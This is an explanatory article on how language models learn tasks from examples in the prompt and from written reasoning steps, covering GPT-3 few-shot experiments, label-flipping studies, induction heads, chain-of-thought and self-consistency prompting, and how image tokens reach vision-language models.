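# In-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting, and how far they carry over from text to images

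## How a language model reads text and pictures

In-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting are ways to improve a language model's output by changing its input, without retraining it. In-context learning adds worked examples of a task to the input. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers developed both methods between 2020 and 2022 on models that read and wrote only text. Today's leading models also accept images, which raises the question of whether the methods transfer. They could transfer in three senses: the format could extend to prompts with pictures, the methods could improve accuracy on images as well, or they could work on images for the same reason that they work on text. A model may accept prompts with pictures even if the methods don't transfer in the other two senses.

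### Tokens and the prediction loop

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, which all come from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The amount of text in a token differs somewhat between model families. As a rule of thumb, a token in Google's Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to the developer platform Firebase.

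Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary that it comes next. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that combine vision and language, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ is the first token, t₂ the second, and the vertical bar means "given". During training, the model makes these predictions on very large amounts of text. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so typing a question into the model changes only its input.

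Most current language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. In each layer, the model updates the vector at one position with a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. To set the weights, it computes a "query" from the vector it is updating and a "key" from each of the others, and it gives more weight to vectors whose keys better match the query. In a model that writes from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Attention lets an example early in the input affect an answer that comes later.

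The prompt is the input that the user supplies. To answer it, the model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks either the most likely one or one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence, until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. This is called autoregressive generation. Everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next, so both useful intermediate results and mistakes are available to all later tokens, just as if the user had typed them.

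The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 may be input and up to 128,000 output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists windows of one million tokens for its main Claude models. If Firebase's rule of thumb roughly holds for other model families, one million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words.

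### The two methods as prompts

A short in-context learning prompt can look like this:

```
Ottawa: Canada
Nairobi: Kenya
Lima:
```

Nothing in the prompt states the task, but a model that writes the most probable continuation writes "Peru". Each solved line is a demonstration. A prompt with k demonstrations is called "k-shot", so this one is 2-shot. Asking for Lima's country without any demonstrations is zero-shot. "Few-shot" loosely means with a small number of demonstrations.

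A chain-of-thought prompt can use the same layout, with steps in the demonstration:

```
A tray holds 6 cups, and each cup holds 3 spoons.
How many spoons do 4 trays hold?
One tray holds 6 × 3 = 18 spoons. Four trays hold
4 × 18 = 72 spoons. The answer is 72.
```

A shop has 5 boxes of 8 pens and sells 12 pens.
How many pens remain?
```

The model is now likely to write out similar steps: "The boxes hold 5 × 8 = 40 pens. 40 − 12 = 28. The answer is 28." When it predicts "28", the number 40 is already in its input. If the demonstration had contained only "The answer is 72", the model would probably have given only a number too. Researchers call this direct answering and usually use it as the baseline for measuring what the written steps add. This example combines in-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting, since the model learns to write steps from a demonstration. A zero-shot chain-of-thought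 prompt uses an instruction to get the steps instead.

### From pixels to image tokens

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. According to Vo, modern ones have an image encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects the two.

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The most common type of encoder, the vision transformer, cuts this grid into square patches that do not overlap. It puts the numbers from each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a trained matrix, which produces one vector per patch. It then adds information about the patch's position to the vector, because attention by itself does not take into account where a patch is in the image. Finally, the vectors pass through layers of attention, where each patch can use information from every other patch.

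LLaVA-1.5 makes a convenient worked case. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built this open model from existing parts and trained it in about a day on eight graphics processors. It takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, and its encoder uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels:

- 336 / 14 = 24 patches along each side
- 24 × 24 = 576 patches in the image
- 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers in each patch

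The encoder therefore produces 576 vectors, and the language model receives 576 image tokens. These take up about as much of the context window as 350 to 460 English words. Using one token per pixel would require 112,896 tokens.

The encoder's vectors are not yet in a form that the language model can use, since the two networks come from separate training runs and their vectors may differ even in length. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is a version of CLIP, whose training pushes the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A projector converts such vectors into the language model's format. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single trained matrix W:

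H = W · Z

Z holds the encoder's output, and H holds vectors the same size as word embeddings. Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. In their tests on a smaller version of the model, this raised the score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, from 1323.8 to 1355.2. The gain was modest, and the single matrix had already done strikingly well. It needed only about 600,000 image-text pairs to connect a trained encoder to a trained language model. A second round of training then adjusts the language model itself on questions and instructions about images.

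After the projector, image and text tokens form one sequence, and the model applies attention across both. Unlike text tokens, which always come from a finite vocabulary, image tokens of this kind have no vocabulary entry and can be any vector.

Cross-attention is the main alternative to putting all the tokens in one sequence. DeepMind's Flamingo, an early example, keeps the language model's weights frozen and inserts extra layers between the existing ones. In these layers, the text positions supply the queries and the image vectors supply the keys, so the text can draw on the picture at several depths in the network. The image vectors take up no places in the text sequence. According to Vo, the projector has the advantage of leaving the language model almost unchanged, while cross-attention lets words and picture interact more closely. Vo adds that memory limits and context length often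 determine the choice in practice, and some models combine both designs.

A few recent models drop the separate encoder. In *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, Lacombe and Martins (2026) describe the Google model as "unified" and "encoder-free".

The number of tokens per image is a design choice that varies widely between models. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 takes a larger image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens. Each token covers 56 by 56 pixels, sixteen times the area that a token covers in LLaVA-1.5. Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL uses more tokens for larger images. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) gives one token for every 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 121 tokens for our 336-pixel image. Google's Gemini models let the developer choose 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens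 per image, but Google does not disclose the architecture behind these numbers. The makers of closed models generally do not publish their rules for counting image tokens, so *Optical Reasoning* (2026) had to apply Qwen's formula to all the models in its comparison.

Even at moderate resolutions, an image tends to take up more tokens than the question about it. *CARES* (2025) counts the tokens in a prompt with one image and 100 tokens of text. With the earlier model Qwen2.5-VL, the image accounts for 59% of the tokens at 336 by 336 pixels and 85% at 672 by 672. The image's share is larger when the text is shorter, and on InfoVQA, a benchmark of questions about infographics, the text averages 24 tokens.

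Attention mixes information from the surroundings into each image token, so the same pixels can have quite different representations depending on what surrounds them. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, showed two models a set of objects twice, once in the full scene and once with everything else painted grey. They compared the vectors of the patches lying entirely on the object, where the pixels were the same both times. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity across the layers of the network was 0.57 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.68 in InternVL3.5.

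### Images in, text out

Most vision-language models accept pictures and answer in words. Vo's formula for such a model, with v for the image tokens, makes the asymmetry visible:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

The image v appears only to the right of the bar, so every prediction can depend on the picture. The model predicts only text tokens, which the loop adds to the sequence.

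The leading commercial models follow this pattern. OpenAI lists text and images as input for GPT-6 Astra and only text as output, though the model can call a separate tool to generate images. Anthropic lists text and image input and text output for all its current models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, from the generation before Gemini 4, also accepts video, audio and PDF files but returns only text.

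In-context learning puts its demonstrations in the input, so a prompt can include solved examples with pictures if the model can handle more than one image. LLaVA-1.5 does not do this well, which Liu and colleagues list among its limitations. In chain-of-thought prompting, the steps are part of the output, so a model that can output only text has to put them into words, even when the problem is about shapes or positions that a person would rather sketch.

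In their survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement "thinking about images" and consider it a bottleneck because the model encodes the picture once and then reasons only in language. LLaVA-1.5 keeps all 576 image tokens in its context window and can attend to any of them each time it predicts a new word, so the survey overstates the problem when it describes the encoded picture as a single feature vector. But the encoding doesn't change, so if a detail was too fine for the patches to capture, the model can't recover it by writing more text. It would need a new image, such as an enlarged crop from an outside tool.

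Some models produce images. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* takes text and images as input and returns both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Nano Banana separately from the main Gemini line, with the description "Create and edit detailed images".

A model can also predict pictures if they have entries in its vocabulary. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model that works this way. Its image tokenizer replaces each area of 16 by 16 pixels with one code from a fixed list, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes. These codes come directly after the text tokens in the model's vocabulary. During training, the model has to predict image codes as well as read them, just as it does with words. The tokenizer itself was trained only to reconstruct pixels, without the captions used to train an encoder like CLIP. With this kind of vocabulary, a picture can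 in principle be part of either the context or the predicted output, and a reasoning step could be an image.

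## In-context learning: learning a task from examples in the prompt

A formula makes the definition of in-context learning exact. Suppose a prompt contains k demonstrations, each with an input xᵢ and its answer yᵢ, followed by a query x. The model's answer ŷ is the most probable continuation:

ŷ = argmax over y of p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed, and "argmax" picks the y with the highest probability. In the capital-city prompt above, k is 2, the query is "Lima" and the most probable y is "Peru". In a classification task, y comes from a short list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The demonstrations affect the answer only as part of the input, so they don't affect the next conversation unless the user includes them again.

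Fine-tuning, the older way to use examples, changes θ by training the model further on them. This typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The change is permanent, whereas demonstrations take up space in the context window in every prompt that uses them.

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "Name the country of each city", instead of examples. Brown and colleagues count both as in-context learning. The term traditionally refers to learning from examples, according to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), though some researchers also apply it to other ways of using the context.

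It is harder to tell whether a model is learning a task or recognising one it already knows. A model that already associates Lima with Peru only has to infer from the examples that the task is to name each city's country. If demonstrations never did more than this, "learning" would be the wrong word.

### The GPT-3 experiments

Brown and colleagues trained eight language models of similar design, from 125 million weights up to the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested each model in three conditions. The zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, and the one-shot prompts added a single demonstration. The few-shot prompts held as many demonstrations as fitted into the context window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100, which the researchers drew at random from the task's training data. GPT-3 had the following accuracy, in per cent:

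| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

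The gains have different causes. On LAMBADA, the demonstrations mostly clarify the form of the answer, which is exactly one word that ends the sentence. The passage alone doesn't indicate this, so a model also gives some probability to longer continuations. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make the format clear, but a single one made the results worse.

The symbol task, in which GPT-3 had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession", looks more like learning, because such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text and GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples. It failed on reversed words even with 100 demonstrations. All the word puzzles are awkward for a model that reads tokens, because tokens usually contain several letters and the model has to take them apart.

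The gains from demonstrations often grew with model size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster than zero-shot accuracy as the models got larger. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10. On ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models stayed close to chance even with demonstrations, while few-shot GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result at the time.

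Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks from its training. They suspected that this varies by task. They argued that GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but that it probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt.

### Random, flipped and invented labels

Researchers can test what a model learns from its demonstrations by changing their answers. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones, so "The movie is great" might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple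 choice, and the models still did clearly better than with no demonstrations.

The demonstrations must therefore have helped in some way other than by giving correct answers. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source, performance usually fell by a further 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real set of labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. Removing the pairing of inputs and labels altogether eliminated most or all of the demonstrations' benefit. These results suggest that the demonstrations showed the models the kind of input, the possible answers and the format, and that the models had already learned most of what else the task required.

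Some results differed from the averages. One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news when the labels were random, and nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and vice versa, a model that follows the examples gets the test questions wrong by the normal standard. In two-label tasks, accuracy well below 50% therefore shows that the model has followed the reversed labels over what it learned in training. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, went as low as 31%. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 fell only to about chance.

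These findings are compatible because random and reversed labels test different things. In a two-label task, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, and the rest follow no alternative rule. Even a model that could learn a new rule from the prompt would have none to learn, so it would do best to rely on its prior. Reversed labels follow a consistent rule, so they can reveal an ability that random labels hide. The choice of models also matters. The largest model Min and colleagues tested was GPT-3, which did not follow reversed labels in the later experiment either.

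Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two abilities names. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations and applying what the model already knows about it. Formally, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

so it makes no difference which label goes with which input. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. To measure recognition, Pan and colleagues used random labels. To measure learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that only the pairs could reveal which label meant what.

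Across 16 datasets and three model families, task recognition hardly improved with model size or with more demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations. Task learning improved with both. With just 16 demonstrations, the full GPT-3 and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, did as well with arbitrary labels as with real ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that in-context learning emerges at around 100 billion weights, which is too high even for task learning in these experiments and far too high for task recognition.

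GPT-3 could thus learn what an arbitrary number stood for, but not that "negative" meant positive, which required overcoming a strong prior. Later open models had similar trouble. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the default ones.

A model that can use arbitrary labels may still not have learned the whole task from the examples. It may recognise that the reviews differ in sentiment, a distinction it knows from training, and learn only which sentiment each label, 0 or 1, stands for. Pan and colleagues accept that some of what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training,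 and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

### Induction heads

Researchers have proposed three explanations of how a network with fixed weights can learn a task from examples in its prompt. The most concrete one concerns attention heads. A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own trained query and key weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern: if token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

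One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book. If we treat each word as one token, the mechanism works like this when the model reaches "Mrs" for a second time:

1. At the earlier "Dursley", a head in a lower layer has already stored the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", the induction head looks for positions whose previous token was "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
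3. It copies "Dursley" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, but it can also cause errors. In one passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they formed induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, because forming induction heads requires combining heads across layers. When the researchers modified the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the improvement too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only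 models eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The researchers did not run this removal test on their large models, where the evidence is mostly correlational. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a broader measure than few-shot accuracy. Repeated names and phrases can account for much of that difference.

Literal copying isn't enough to complete our prompt with capital cities. After "Lima:", a head that copies whatever followed the previous colon would favour "Kenya". Olsson and colleagues propose that some induction heads match tokens that are similar but not identical, which would help the model find the relevant lines. But "Peru" isn't in the prompt, so another part of the network has to supply it.

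Later experiments suggest that different attention heads play different roles in in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing all induction heads from three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion became much worse, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. For few-shot tasks, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that "function vector" heads, whose output represents the task shown in the demonstrations, matter most. These overlap little with induction heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate heads for the two abilities that Pan and colleagues distinguished, task recognition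 and task learning, and groups induction heads with those for recognition.

### Implicit Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the training text. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts it well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. They argue that the model makes the same inference when it reads demonstrations:

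p(answer | prompt) = Σ over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Their example gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then continues "Marie Curie was". Biographies often move from a name to a nationality, so the demonstrations make the concept "nationality" probable, which in turn makes "Polish" probable. Each further demonstration adds evidence. Suppose the concepts "nationality" and "occupation" start out equally likely and every demonstration is four times as probable under "nationality". After three demonstrations, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 in favor of "nationality".

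Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows. Joining unrelated examples causes confusion, because ordinary text rarely jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. The main condition is that the evidence within each example outweighs this confusion. The researchers then trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy increased with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept. In-context learning worked in LSTMs, an older type of network without transformer attention, so induction heads can't be the only possible mechanism.

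This account explains the random-label results well, because the inputs, the possible labels and the layout all provide evidence about the concept, even if the labels are wrong. It explains new tasks less well. In the artificial data, the models failed on concepts that were absent from training, and the proof assumes that the right concept is among those the model knows. Large models may know very general concepts, such as "the text assigns arbitrary codes to categories", which would cover invented labels, but the theory predicts little unless someone can say which concepts a model has. *Belief Dynamics* extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

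### An implicit learning algorithm

A third account is that the model literally learns from the examples in its prompt. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a model's weights in the direction that most quickly reduces its error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the same prediction as a step of gradient descent without changing its weights.

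They considered the task of fitting a linear rule y = Wx to N demonstrations. The error is the average of ½‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖², and one step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a query x after this step is

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This has the form of attention. The layer compares the query x with each key xᵢ and adds up the answers yᵢ, weighted by how well each key matches. Suppose there are two demonstrations, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and the learning rate is 0.4. One step of gradient descent changes W from 0 to 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. Attention computes the same prediction directly, as 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, without storing the rule "multiply by 2" in the network's permanent weights.

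To test whether trained networks use this construction, Von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers on many such regression problems. The layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. However, the researchers left out the softmax, the standard operation that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. They also trained the layers specifically to solve regression problems from examples, while a language model learns from ordinary text. They expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

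*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises both objections and reports tests on LLaMA-7B, a model trained in the ordinary way. In-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the demonstrations and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The paper concludes that their equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

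The three accounts may be compatible. The Bayesian account describes what a good predictor should infer, gradient descent is one procedure for learning from the examples, and induction heads are components that researchers can find and remove. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of their gradient-descent mechanism. Induction heads have the best causal evidence, but it is strongest for small models and repeated sequences. No account yet explains the full range of few-shot behaviour in a large model.

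### More demonstrations and newer models

GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens limited most early work to a few dozen demonstrations. Longer windows made "many-shot" prompts with hundreds or thousands possible, and *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) cites earlier studies in which they did substantially better than few-shot prompts. Some tasks need many-shot prompts. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) includes a test in which the model sorts requests into 151 categories, each labeled with a number. The model can learn what each number means only from the demonstrations, so it takes at least 151 to show every category once.

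Adding more demonstrations can also reduce accuracy. In *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 demonstrations to 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance rose and then declined in every model tested, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. In one of its comparisons, three demonstrations worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that earlier studies with hundreds of demonstrations also got their best results with fewer than the maximum they tested. One likely reason is that models often miss information in the middle of a long context. The declines in *AdapShot* come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the best number of demonstrations may be quite different for today's largest models.

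Users now mostly work with instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow written requests. These models rely less on demonstrations to identify the task. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. At 8 billion weights, the tuned model was 9.6 points better at learning the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". But when the demonstrations used reversed labels, no Flan-PaLM model followed them often enough for its accuracy on the original labels to fall below chance. Instruction tuning had improved task learning, but it had strengthened the models' priors even more.

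Demonstrations still help current models when the prompt defines something new. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to find the item two steps to the right in a graph of fruit names. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to low and allowed only a one-item answer. Stronger models gained substantially from demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 of them. Accuracy was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the path through the graph in the query, so the models did more than rule out unlikely answers.

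For reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought without being prompted for one, worked examples can lower accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports tests on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using examples that were relevant to each problem and contained full reasoning. One example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. These figures are rough because AIME has only 30 problems a year, but accuracy also fell on GPQA Diamond, by 4 to 8% with three examples. Unfamiliar style can't fully explain the losses, because some of the models had been trained on reasoning in the same style.

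### In what sense this is reasoning

In-context learning can be a form of inductive reasoning, in which the model infers a rule from a few cases and applies it to a new one. The symbol puzzles and the invented labels are the best examples, because the model had to get at least part of the rule from the prompt. If the demonstrations only help the model recognise a familiar task, the process is closer to recall.

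Demonstrations that include reasoning don't always improve induction either. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models had to find hypotheses that explained a set of observations. Eight demonstrations with step-by-step proofs helped on the more complex problems if the demonstrations had the same structure as the question. Simpler demonstrations didn't significantly improve the results.

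With plain input–answer pairs, the model writes only its answer. Any rule it has inferred stays inside the network, where the user can't check it, and the model has no written intermediate results to build on. Chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples gets the model to write those results down. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts this as in-context learning too.

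## Chain-of-thought prompting: writing out steps before the answer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their demonstrations put the steps before the answer, as in the earlier prompt about trays and spoons.

Let x stand for the prompt, z₁, …, zₘ for the steps and y for the answer. The model then generates the steps and the answer with probability

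p(z₁, …, zₘ, y | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(y | x, z₁, …, zₘ)

Direct answering uses only one factor, p(y | x). Chain-of-thought prompting uses a product of several factors, and the last one conditions the answer y on the written steps as well as x, so the steps can change the answer.

An explanation written after the answer can't have this effect, even if it contains the same words. The product then starts with p(y | x), as in direct answering, so the answer doesn't depend on the explanation. Wei and colleagues tested both orders with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems with direct answering, 6.1% with the reasoning after the answer and 14.3% with the reasoning before it.

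### The founding experiments

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had already trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad contains the steps of long addition: 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to one billion weights on sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Models above a certain size could do these sums with a scratchpad, but no model could without one. On numbers with nine or ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size.

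Scratchpads also worked in prompts. Given four demonstrations, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when the demonstrations left out the steps and 20.1% when they included them. But when Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 programming tasks and asked it to predict what Python programs would output, it was right 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without. The results with a scratchpad improved when they added training data.

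Nye and colleagues suggested several reasons why a scratchpad helps. The model can spend more computation on harder problems, and it can store intermediate results in the text and look them up later. Writing results down also keeps small errors from building up over many steps, because a number inside the network is a slightly imprecise vector, while the written token is exactly "6" or exactly "7".

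Wei and colleagues showed that large models can write useful steps without any training for it. They wrote eight demonstrations by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic benchmarks. These are the results on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
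| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 family | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM model slightly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a second model that checked its solutions. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion weights. The threshold seems less definite in their own table, where PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion weights and gained more than LaMDA did at 137 billion.

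The wording of the demonstrations mattered little for arithmetic. When three people each wrote steps for the same questions, LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K. Wording mattered more for other tasks. When the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the steps. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

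Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the demonstrations altogether. Their method, zero-shot chain of thought, uses two prompts:

1. The first contains the question and the sentence "Let's think step by step." The model continues with its reasoning.
2. The second contains the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes it with the answer.

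Asking OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to write out steps, without giving it any demonstrations, raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight demonstrations without steps gave only 15.6%, and eight with steps gave 48.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from writing steps at all. The model must have learned to do this during training, so the demonstrations in Wei and colleagues' prompts probably served largely to show it that the task called for steps.

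Some zero-shot gains depend on how the researchers ask for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% with direct answering to 54.8% with a chain of thought. But when Kojima and colleagues ended both prompts with "The answer is", direct answering scored 54.3% and the chain of thought 52.3%, so the low baseline came from the answer format. The gain on GSM8K was almost the same with either ending.

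### Methods that build on the chain

A single chain can go wrong because of one slip. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains for the same question and taking the most common answer. The idea follows from the formula above. The total probability of an answer is the sum over all the chains that could lead to it:

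p(y | x) = Σ over z of p(z, y | x)

There are far too many possible chains to add up, but a random sample gives an estimate. If five chains for the earlier question about pens end in 28, 52, 28, 40 and 28, the method returns 28, the most common answer. It works when correct chains reach the same answer and faulty ones reach different answers. With 40 chains per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability of its chain didn't help, because the model gave correct and incorrect solutions similar probabilities. Generating 40 chains takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one, and the method only works for answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

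Voting doesn't help if most chains fail in the same way, which can happen when a problem is longer than any of the demonstrations. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues address this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) by having the model first break the question into simpler subquestions. The model then answers them in order, and each prompt includes the earlier subquestions and their answers. One of their tasks is to join the last letters of a list of words. To solve "think, machine, learning", the model first finds "ke" for "think, machine" and then adds "g" to get "keg".

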